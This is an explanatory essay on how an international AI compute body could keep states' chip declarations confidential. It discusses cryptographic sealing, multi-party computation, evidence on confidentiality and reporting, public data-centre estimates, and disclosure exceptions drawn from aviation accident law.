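*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps. A company's browser adds a large random number, called a mask, to each salary total. It sends the masked total and the encrypted mask to the university's server, which adds up the masked totals but can't read the masks. The Council decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts the result from the server's sum. Suppose two companies have payrolls of 30 and 50 and choose masks of 700 and 400. The server receives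 730 and 450, which add up to 1,180. The Council adds the masks to get 1,100 and subtracts that from 1,180, which gives the combined payroll of 80. In the real study, at least five companies had to contribute before the server would release a sum.

About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018) report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that 114 companies with 166,705 employees, about 16% of Greater Boston's workforce, took part in 2017. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar that white men earned, and the overall gap was wider than official statistics had suggested. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, the state has since chosen the university to build a similar statewide platform, and a new law requires employers with 100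 or more workers to submit wage data.

The method fails if the Council and the university collude, because they could then subtract each company's mask from its masked total and read its payroll. Lapets and colleagues considered this unlikely because both organisations wanted the study to succeed and would have faced legal trouble for colluding. Some companies still demanded a non-disclosure agreement, even though the data they submitted was meaningless on its own. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with penalties would have been more useful. A compute body could give the two roles to governments that distrust each other, which might work better than a contract.

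Mistakes were hard to fix because nobody could look at individual entries. In a related project with nine companies, one figure was too large for the software, whose limit was about 4.3 billion. The team rebuilt everyone's random parts with a higher limit, but in doing so learned that this company's figure was above 4.3 billion. The team could do less for a company that entered a wrong number that the software accepted, and they warn that recovery from incorrect data is often impossible. If the Varland official who enters the harbour site's chips typed 400,000 instead of 40,000, the mistake could make the total wrong for everyone.

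### Sealing a declaration

The second problem is checking a declaration that a state doesn't want to hand over yet. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a solution for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear and missile sites at the start, but North Korea feared the list would be used to choose targets if the talks failed. Under their scheme, North Korea would write the full list, give the United States a short code that would make any later change to the list detectable, and then reveal the sites one at a time.

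The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits (64 characters). The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit changes the hash completely. In practice, nobody should be able to recover the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. If Varland hands over the hash of its declaration today and the declaration itself next year, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether Varland has changed any numbers.

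A hash alone would protect a chip count poorly. A rival that knows the address of the harbour site and the wording of the form could hash "40,000 chips", "40,001 chips" and so on until it found a match, and an ordinary laptop can try a million possibilities in seconds. Varland therefore adds a long random number, known as a salt, to each entry before hashing it. The rival would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if it is long enough. Philippe and colleagues also include a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving that number.

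The scheme uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, because a single hash of the whole declaration would force Varland to reveal everything at once. Suppose the tree has four entries: the harbour site, the inland site, the defence site and an empty location. Varland hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It then hashes those two results into a single root and sends only the root to the inspectors.

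Varland opens the inland entry by revealing it and its salt, along with the hash of the harbour entry and the combined hash of the other two. The inspectors hash the inland entry with its salt, combine that hash with the harbour hash, combine the result with the last hash, and check that the final hash matches the root. They then know that the inland entry was in the original declaration, and they have learned nothing about the other three.

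The North Korean version gives every place in the country its own position in the tree. A grid with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, about 1.15 miles north to south and 0.89 miles east to west, has 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each position holds either a sealed description of a site or a sealed statement that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites, so nearly all the entries would be statements that there is no site. The tree has 18 levels, so the state opens one entry by revealing it along with 18 hashes.

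This grid helps inspectors look for sites missing from a declaration. If the United States suspects there is a site in a valley, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea can prove whether it declared one there. If it didn't, inspectors go and look, while a declared site can be inspected later. Either way, North Korea learns which valley the United States was watching, so an intelligence service may hesitate to ask.

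A state can also seal the parts of an entry separately. Varland might reveal the address and power capacity of its inland site first, the chip counts just before an inspection, and the list of users only in a dispute. Sealing would also improve on the nuclear agency's practice of reading sensitive documents on a state's own premises. The document could stay in Varland while the body kept its hash, so inspectors returning a year later could tell if anyone had altered it.

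### What a sealed declaration can prove

A hash proves that Varland hasn't changed its declaration, but the declaration may have been false from the start. Inspectors still have to open some entries and count the chips. How much they learn depends on who chooses the entries. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and lies about ten. If inspectors open 20 entries at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one entry is false, the chance is 20%. If the state chooses the order, it will leave the false entries until last, and Philippe and colleagues accept that North Korea might insist on choosing.

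The treaty would have to specify what happens both when an entry turns out to be false and when a state refuses to open one. Otherwise a state could seal its declaration correctly and then refuse to open the entries that matter.

Hiding locations is less useful for AI chips than for missiles, because the addresses of large data centres are usually known already. The scheme would still hide chip counts, users and planned construction. Data centres also change faster than missile bases, so Varland would have to seal a new declaration every few months. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each new declaration include a hash of the previous one, so that a state can't later alter its past declarations.

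Sealed entries produce no statistics until someone opens them. Newer designs try to provide some information earlier by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines these proofs with sealed records to show that a state is within a treaty's limits while keeping the details confidential. Varland could similarly prove that its sealed chip counts total less than 100,000, though the proof would cover only the chips it had declared.

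A state could even use sealed declarations without a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a state that promises to limit how many missiles it keeps in silos. A public source of random numbers determines which of the silos declared empty will be checked, and the state opens those for satellites to photograph. Nothing comparable would work for chips, because satellite images can show a data centre's roof and cooling equipment but not how many processors are inside.

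### Checking data that inspectors never read

Even a well-planned opening shows the inspectors some entries. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious approach called verifiable confidential computing, in which a computer examines the full data and people see only the result. Ideally, a state can prove that everything it did with its computers was within the rules without anyone else learning what it did.

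The approach builds on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips. The processor keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and it can produce a signed statement of which program is running. Two rivals can therefore agree on a program, each enter secret data, and trust that it will output only the agreed answer.

In the full scheme, a state's data centre produces hashes of its code, data and results as it works, and both sides receive the hashes. The state later sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two sides have built and inspected together. Machines there check that the data match the hashes and run the other side's tests, which also stay secret. Both sides receive the results of these checks, and the neutral centre deletes the data.

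A compute body could start with something much simpler. If Varland declared 62,000 chips and exporters' records showed 70,000 shipped there, the neutral computer would load Varland's sealed register and the exporters' records, compare the serial numbers, and report only that the gap exceeds 5%. The exporters would not see where Varland keeps its chips, and Varland would not see their customer records.

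The questions have to be fixed in advance, or the answers will gradually reveal the data. If a rival can repeatedly ask whether Varland has more than a certain number of chips, choosing each number based on the previous answers, 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to find any exact total from 0 to 131,071. Harack and colleagues raise a similar concern about comparing a state's description of its power grid with another state's estimates. A badly designed exchange could reveal where the state's main power loads are, and could also show the state how much foreign intelligence services know.

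Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that achieves the full ideal, though they think a good approximation is possible within a few years of serious effort. The main obstacles are:

- **Trust in the hardware.** Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust that an American processor has no back door. Harack and colleagues suggest simpler devices that record network traffic, which both sides could inspect or build together.
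- **Scale.** According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once, while large training runs use hundreds or thousands.
- **Break-ins.** Few if any institutions can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and the neutral data centre would be an obvious target.

The limit on scale matters for checking training runs but hardly affects checking declarations. A register of a few million serial numbers is a small file, and one processor could compare two such registers. Comparing sealed registers therefore looks like a realistic early use for a body that only collects declarations. The body would still need inspectors, because no program can verify from a file that a serial number belongs to a chip that exists.

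### Records that must stay secret for decades

Some entries, such as the layout of a military site's power supply, may stay sensitive for decades. A foreign intelligence service can copy encrypted records today and wait until it can read them.

The random parts in secret sharing are safe against any future computer, because a missing part could be any number. The weak point is the encryption that protects the parts in transit. The Boston study encrypted its masks with 1024-bit RSA, which is no longer safe against a well-equipped attacker. Anyone who had copied both the encrypted masks and the masked totals could break the key and recover every company's payroll. Longer RSA keys would take longer to break, but a large quantum computer would break those too. Harack and colleagues expect the general methods to remain secure against quantum computers once newer algorithms replace the vulnerable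 ones. But replacing an algorithm doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. For a few dozen states that report every quarter, diplomats could carry the random numbers by hand instead.

A sealed declaration can fail in two ways. If someone finds two texts with the same hash, a state could prepare two declarations and later open whichever suits it. If someone learns to work backwards from a hash, the sealed entries are no longer secret. Philippe and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts in the first way and 2²⁵⁶ in the second. Both are far more attempts than any computer could make, but the estimates hold only if nobody finds a shortcut. Researchers found one for an older function, SHA-1, and in 2017 they produced two different PDF files with the same hash. In 2019, Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attempt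 to work backwards from a hash made with the functions that the US standards agency recommends, though nobody has proved that it can't be done.

They recommend combining several hash functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains secure, and sealing the declarations again if doubts arise. Sealing again stops a state from swapping its declaration, but it can't restore secrecy, because rivals will still have the old hashes. Handing over separate hashes from several functions also makes it harder for the state to cheat, but gives an attacker several chances to recover the entry.

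A very long salt protects secrecy better. If the salt is much longer than the hash, practically any chip count could produce the same hash when combined with some salt. As long as the hash function behaves as designed and Varland keeps the salt to itself, even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell whether Varland had sealed 40,000 chips or 4,000. Once the body no longer needs to check an old entry, Varland could destroy the salt, and then nobody, including Varland, could open the entry.

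## Does confidentiality make states report more?

The case for keeping compute declarations secret depends on a claim about behaviour, that states will report more if they trust the body to keep their data to itself. A simple inequality shows what this involves. A state reports if

B > p × H

where B is the benefit of taking part, p is the chance that the data reach a rival, and H is the harm if they do. This is only an illustration, because nobody can measure these quantities for a real state. With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100, the chance of exposure has to stay below 10%.

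That limit is harder to meet over several years. If the benefit of 10 covers four years of membership, a 3% risk of a leak each year is too high, because it adds up to more than 11%. Confidentiality rules reduce p, but a body can also reduce H by asking for less detail, or raise B by offering something in return, such as easier access to chips. If membership were worth 20 to Varland, it could tolerate any chance of exposure below 20%.

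The inequality leaves out the option of lying. Varland could omit its air base from the declaration and still receive the full benefit, with less to lose from a leak. So even if confidentiality leads states to submit more declarations, the body won't necessarily learn more.

Researchers have only indirect evidence on whether confidentiality makes states report more. A direct test would mean asking similar states for the same data with and without a promise of secrecy.

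### Intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies what governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about each other. A government that catches another cheating often has a reason to keep quiet. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States withheld them, even though publishing them would have helped other countries put pressure on Pakistan.

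In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson attribute this reluctance to the risk of revealing how a government got its information. The target can then change its phones, move its equipment or arrest the informant. After the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. An international body can reduce this risk if it can act on such evidence without circulating it.

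To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the Agency and analysed all nuclear proliferation cases. They conclude that when the Agency got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is plausible, but the second is harder to attribute to confidentiality alone. When the Agency tightened its confidentiality rules in the 1990s, it also gained wider access to sites and began to collect environmental samples, either of which could have discouraged secret facilities. The willingness to share may also have led to the stricter rules, since governments that already wanted to share would have pressed the Agency to protect their secrets first. Researchers can count only the disclosures that have since become known.

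The larger problem for a compute body is that a tip differs from a declaration. A state that reports a rival's hidden reactor risks losing a source but gains pressure on the rival. If Varland declares its own chips, it risks its own security without incriminating anyone. The study is therefore much stronger support for keeping tips about Varland's undeclared chips secret than for keeping Varland's register secret. Tips are still worth having, and Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control, despite the risks to both the intelligence agencies and the verifying body.

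One example in Carnegie and Carson's book is closer to self-reporting. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada had a lot of information that could have helped clear it, but withheld much of it. Carnegie and Carson use the case to argue that states may prefer looking guilty to exposing sensitive commercial data. They may be right, but a government with damaging documents would also withhold them.

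Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy also gives well-informed states influence, because those states can choose which violations to report. The United States could report Varland's hidden chips and say nothing about an ally's. Other members wouldn't notice the unequal treatment if all the tips were secret.

### Monitoring that exposes a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, deal more directly with what a state reveals about itself. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. Both would gain from a deal that spared them an arms race, but the deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. In a simplified form, without the model's discount for future gains, the condition is

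[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before anyone can stop it, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater forfeits. G is what the cheater gains from the new weapons compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

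With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 and the expected loss is 2 + 8τ, so a state doesn't gain on average from cheating if τ is at least 37.5%. A state that can arm faster needs closer watching, since if λ rises to 0.3, the expected gain is 8, the expected loss is 3 + 7τ, and τ has to be at least about 71%.

But closer monitoring also lets the other state learn where to strike or how to win an arms race. Above some level of monitoring, that state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If that level is 60%, a deal is possible for the slower state, which can accept any monitoring between 37.5% and 60%, but not for the faster state, which would have to accept at least 71%.

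Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without it, the two states in their model always reach a deal, no matter how tempting it is to cheat, because the arming state can let inspectors go anywhere at no risk to itself.

Their most striking case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looked for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to hide weapons work were also his residences. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and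 the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Varland, with fewer chips than one large American cluster, might similarly refuse to declare them because this would reveal how few it has.

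When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, they solved this problem by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Officials who call a disclosure dangerous may likewise be trying to avoid embarrassment.

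These cases are good evidence that fear of exposure can prevent monitoring, since the fear appears in private British and Iraqi records as well as in public speeches. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, and infer that the trade-off is common because the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. All three cases involved rivals preparing for war, so a body that only collected statistics might meet less resistance.

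According to Coe and Vaynman, a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting everything and revealing only whether the state complied. That is the best theoretical argument for a confidential compute body, but it works only if both sides believe that the body would report cheating and that no rival has infiltrated it. The CIA's activities in Iraq give states reason to fear infiltration. Iran's complaints about leaks from the nuclear agency reflect the same fear, though bombing probably did more to end Iran's cooperation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would pass every entry to two governments, which would remove most of the benefit of having a third party.

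### Where AI compute falls

The trade-off is mild when inspectors need to see only a few places and find few other secrets there. Large civilian data centres fit this description fairly well for counting chips. Like battleships, they are easy to spot on satellite images and take time to build, although they are faster to build than battleships. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a page by the research group Epoch AI.

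Checking what the chips do is more like limiting aircraft in the 1930s, when a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Inspectors could tell the two apart for AI chips only by looking at the computing jobs, where they would also find customers' data, the weights of unreleased models and, at military sites, military secrets.

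Confidentiality therefore does the least to increase reporting of chip counts at large civilian sites, because rivals can partly work these out from outside. It could do the most for reporting on users, computing jobs and military sites, but states would find a promise of secrecy hardest to believe for those entries. Asking states to reveal less about them would probably work better than promising more secrecy. A neutral computer that checks sealed registers and reports only the result would serve the same purpose for chips as the sensor did for missiles.

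### Public ratings that change what states do

Publicity can also influence states, and the evidence for this is at least as good as the evidence for secrecy. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied the United States' annual report on human trafficking, which rates other countries' efforts to stop it. Countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report included them, and also if they were on its "watch list".

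Kelley and Simmons describe several ways a rating can have this effect. Campaigners at home can use a bad rating to demand a new law, the responsible minister may fear for his or her reputation, and investors or aid donors may react. A journalist can also scan a column of ratings in seconds, whereas reading the reports behind them might take weeks.

The World Bank's former Ease of Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how quick and cheap their business regulations were to follow, drew an even more visible response. For *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons read press stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials of 26 countries on the index. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a target rank. Russia, for example, aimed to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

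More than 50 countries had set up committees that used the index to guide reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places on average, while other countries fell 13. They also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. A government that sets up such a committee presumably wants reform already, so the ranking can't explain the whole difference. But Doshi and colleagues also found in an experiment that the rankings changed how professional investors judged a country as a place to invest.

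The same study shows how ratings can go wrong. The index measured rules on paper, but firms in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Critics accused Georgia of gaming the ranking. The World Bank dropped the index in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data.

A compute body shouldn't rank states by their number of chips, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate or to buy more. It could instead publish a yearly list of which states reported on time. In the inequality, being listed as a non-reporter adds a loss for states that stay out. If that loss is 5, a state will report as long as 10 + 5 is more than p × 100, so it can accept a chance of exposure of up to 15% instead of 10%. The body can apply this public pressure while keeping every entry secret.

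The list might not work as well as the trafficking ratings. Kelley and Simmons stress that a rating's influence depends on the issuer's standing, and a new secretariat would not have the standing of the United States. Carnegie and Carson also argue, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that exposing violations may weaken a rule, because it reveals how many states break it and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. If the first list showed that only 20 of 50 states had reported, the other 30 might feel little pressure to report.

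### States without intelligence services

A secret register withholds more from some states than from others. Carnegie and Carson name the United States as the leader in collecting intelligence and list Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France and Israel among the other capable states. These states can estimate Varland's compute without a register. Varland's smaller neighbours can't, so hiding the entries from everyone mainly deprives countries that have no other source of this information.

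Price can also limit who sees the data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a data-centre model that also uses satellite images, but sells it to companies instead of publishing it. An investor may therefore know more about a site than the town council that has to approve its extension.

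Confidentiality also stops outsiders, such as a local grid engineer, from catching errors in the reports, so it has to bring in enough extra reports to make up for those errors. It is not clear that it has done so in the European Union, where most data centres did not report despite the promise of confidentiality. However, a body that checks an arms agreement might receive no declarations at all if it published everything.

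### What anyone can already find out

The harm in the inequality should include only harm from leaked information that rivals don't already have. Two public projects give an idea of how much would be new to them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maps the AI chips that cloud companies rent to the public. In a 2023 pilot study, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, researchers looked at six large providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD member countries hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them.

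The current version of the map automatically queries the public catalogues of seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It places each "availability zone", a location with one or more data centres, in a tier according to the best chip on offer. As the OECD points out, this shows the type of chip but not the quantity, so a zone with eight H100s would look the same as one with 80,000. The map also leaves out private and government clusters, and it doesn't yet cover providers such as Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei. It might show Varland's inland site, which belongs to a US cloud company, but not the harbour or the air base.

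Epoch AI tries to estimate the electrical power and computing capacity of data centres. Its public database has grown from 13 American sites, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it in November 2025, to 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 15 times Varland's total.

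According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers make the estimates by finding a site through news stories, permits or satellite images, then counting the cooling units and the fans on them. They use a model based on hundreds of cooling products to convert these counts into cooling capacity, and from that they estimate how much IT power the site can support. They infer the type of chip from what its owner was buying about three months earlier, then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips.

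Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a single building. An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Varland's 40,000 chips at the harbour, that would mean an estimate between about 29,000 and 56,000, assuming Epoch AI had identified the chip correctly.

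| Line in Varland's declaration | OECD map | Epoch AI's methods |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | types that covered providers offer | estimated number and likely type |
| Location | cloud zone | often the exact site |
| Power capacity | nothing | estimate from cooling equipment or permits |
| Owner | name of the cloud provider | often known from permits or company statements |
| Main users | nothing | often unknown |
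| Planned construction | nothing | permits and cleared land, where available |

Much of the world's AI compute remains hidden. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of it, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database mostly covers sites in the United States, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. All three of Varland's sites are below that size.

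Data centres in China are harder to observe, but outsiders can still estimate the computing power of some. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents if the current estimate for Colossus 2 is right. A state that wanted to hide a site could learn from the published methods which equipment to conceal. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

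Outsiders may thus already know roughly where a large civilian site is, who owns it and how much power it can draw. If what they know accounts for half the possible harm, H falls from 100 to 50 and a state could accept up to a 20% chance of exposure. H stays at 100 for secret users, military sites and construction plans not yet filed. A sensible body would concentrate its protection on those entries, and it might persuade more states to report the others by pointing out how little of that information is still secret.

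The world total is even less secret. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using financial reports and analysts' figures for chip sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A body that collected confidential declarations and published only a world total would make that estimate more accurate but tell the public little new.

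National totals would be more useful, and open data would let outsiders check them to some extent. If the body published a total of 500,000 H100-equivalents for a country where satellite images suggested 900,000 at the large sites alone, researchers could ask for an explanation without seeing any declarations. They could not check the total this way for a country whose chips were spread over dozens of small buildings.

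## When fraud or other wrongdoing justifies disclosure

A researcher who suspects that a national total is too low can only ask for an explanation. The secretariat holds the declaration behind the total, so it may know that the state lied, but a non-redistribution rule without exceptions would forbid it from telling anyone. An exception for "wrongdoing" would solve this, but the word covers at least five situations, with different victims, that call for different amounts of disclosure.

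### Five kinds of wrongdoing

The most obvious case is a state's false declaration. If a state such as Varland knowingly leaves out 20,000 chips, it wrongs the other members, who reported their own chips or accepted limits on the understanding that Varland would do the same. They need to know that Varland lied and roughly how many chips it left out, but they rarely need to see the declaration itself. Varland can't fairly object, because the body promised secrecy in return for honest data. The case for disclosure is weaker if the body only produces statistics, since it could exclude Varland from its totals and say so.

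A company may instead deceive the state that hosts it. If the US cloud company at Varland's inland site hid its 6,000 older chips from Varland's government, publicly accusing Varland would punish it for the company's lie. The secretariat should tell Varland's regulator, which can fine the company. If the secretariat spotted the gap in American export records, it can tell Varland how large the gap is and which company to question, without sharing those records. If Varland then does nothing for a year, it becomes responsible for the false figure.

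A recipient of data may misuse it. For example, a trade official in another state might read about Varland's planned construction and tip off a local chip buyer. Disclosure is easiest to justify in this case because the body can reveal the misuse without repeating the data. It should tell Varland immediately what leaked, and identify the leaker to the members once it has proof. Varland should mostly decide whether the public is told, since the confidentiality rule was there to protect Varland.

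Misconduct by the body's own staff is harder to deal with because the body has a reason to hide it. An inspector might sell a site plan, or a director might change a figure to please a large member. Somebody outside the chain of command has to decide what to disclose.

The hardest case is an unrelated crime that inspectors find by chance. Suppose they compare serial numbers and discover that a smuggler brought 3,000 of the harbour site's chips to Varland in breach of American export law. Varland declared the chips, so it has not broken the compute treaty. American prosecutors would want the serial numbers, and an international body would be uncomfortable withholding evidence of a crime. But if the secretariat handed them over to help with this one case, every state with smuggled chips would leave them out of its next declaration, and the register would lose the chips that are hardest to trace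 by other means.

The body should normally keep quiet about unrelated crimes, which prosecutors can still investigate as they would have without the register. It should make an exception for danger to life. If inspectors checking computing jobs found a customer designing a dangerous virus, for example, the body should warn the host state and anyone else at risk without waiting for a vote. Warning the host state would be useless if its government were using its declared chips to find and arrest dissidents. A generous reading of the exception could cover this case, but governments that do this would then probably refuse inspections of how they use their chips.

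### The parts of an exception

A written exception to confidentiality first has to name the conduct it covers. It could cover a state that knowingly gave false data, or that could have given correct data and did not. This would be better than "misreporting", which is too broad because it includes honest mistakes.

The exception also needs a standard of proof, which should be higher for a wider audience. Reasonable suspicion is enough to question Varland privately. The secretariat might have to show that a violation is more likely than not before it tells the governing board, and provide clear and convincing evidence before the board publicly accuses a state. A threshold of seriousness, which could be 5% of the national total, would exclude trivial errors. An undeclared site would always count, whatever its size.

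The accused state should be able to respond to the accusation before anyone outside the secretariat learns of it, except in an emergency. The people who investigate a case should not also decide it, and the accused state should have no vote.

The exception should set separate limits on who receives the information and how much detail they receive, because drafters can easily confuse the two. A panel of three experts might need every serial number, while the public needs only a one-sentence statement. With separate limits, a decision to inform the public doesn't release the whole file.

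An independent reviewer should examine each disclosure afterwards. The reviewer can't restore confidentiality but can publicly correct a false accusation, and officials who expect a review will probably be more careful.

### How aviation law weighs secrecy against justice

Air accident investigators depend on candour from people who may have caused the crash. The rules that protect this candour come from annexes to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. These rules include nearly all the parts of an exception described above.

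Annex 13 covers aircraft accident investigations. Under Standard 5.12, a state may not release certain records for purposes other than accident investigation unless its designated authority decides that disclosure or use "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or future ones. The protected records are cockpit recordings, witness statements, messages between people who operated the aircraft, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' opinions and the draft report.

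ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) breaks the decision whether to disclose information into five steps. For example, an airline facing a lawsuit might ask for a witness statement.

1. The authority identifies the public interest behind the request, here a fair trial. Public curiosity does not generally count.
2. It checks that the rule protects the record. Cockpit recordings have protection wherever they are, but other records have it only while the investigators hold or control them.
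3. It sends the airline to the original source if there is one, in this case the witness.
4. It checks that the court cannot settle an essential disputed fact without the statement.
5. It weighs the reasons for and against disclosure.

For the last step, Annex 13 lists nine factors: the purpose of the record, the requester's intended use, harm to anyone's rights or interests, consent, safeguards against further spread, whether the record can be anonymised or summarised, any urgent need to prevent a serious risk to life or health, the record's sensitivity, and signs that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent may have caused the accident. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, and wilful misconduct is, roughly, doing something one knows to be wrong. National law defines the terms exactly.

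Different authorities may decide different requests. ICAO suggests that a court could decide requests made for a trial, while an administrative body could decide requests from newspapers. No authority may release cockpit audio or images to the public, however strong the arguments are, but the final report can quote a relevant transcript.

Annex 19 covers the safety data that states and airlines collect routinely, such as a mechanic's voluntary report of a mistake. It allows an exception in any one of three situations:

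- The facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity may have caused the occurrence.
- Release is necessary for the proper administration of justice, and its benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting.
- Release is necessary to maintain or improve safety, and its benefits outweigh the same harm.

The misconduct exception in Annex 19 has no balancing test, unlike the other two exceptions. In Annex 13, misconduct is only one of nine factors. A compute body should follow Annex 13. Under Annex 19, facts suggesting that Varland *may* have lied would be enough to justify disclosing its file, and many honest states will at some point have figures that look wrong.

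In June 2025 ICAO's council adopted an amendment to Annex 19, applicable from 26 November 2026. The summary in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) lists stronger provisions on sharing safety information but no change to the exceptions. The same letter notes that a standard binds a state except where the state has notified ICAO of a difference. Governments can thus opt out of the protections. A compute treaty could hardly allow this, because other governments would not know what secrecy to expect.

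### The Shoreham air crash

On 22 August 2015, a vintage Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police wanted material from the government's accident investigators, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The High Court ruled on this in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), apparently the first case of its kind in England and Wales.

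The judges refused to release what Hill had told the investigators and called such a release "almost inconceivable". Disclosure would make future witnesses speak less freely, and it would be unfair because the AAIB, unlike the police, can compel people to answer. The police were free to interview Hill themselves. The court also refused to release test-flight and engineering reports.

The court did release film from cameras inside the cockpit. The film was a direct record of the flight, so it could be very useful to the police. The cameras had been installed voluntarily, for leisure and private commercial reasons, so the judges doubted that disclosure would stop other pilots from installing them. The police could show the film only to their experts, the prosecutors and the defence, and had to return it after any criminal proceedings.

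A compute declaration resembles the pilot's statements more than the film, because a treaty would compel states to make it. It would be unfair in the same way to require a company to tell its government about its chips and then let a prosecutor use the answer against it. The court's procedure is also worth copying. The court heard the general arguments in public, the sensitive facts with only the police and the government present, and the most sensitive material without the police. The judges put their reasons on that material in a confidential annex.

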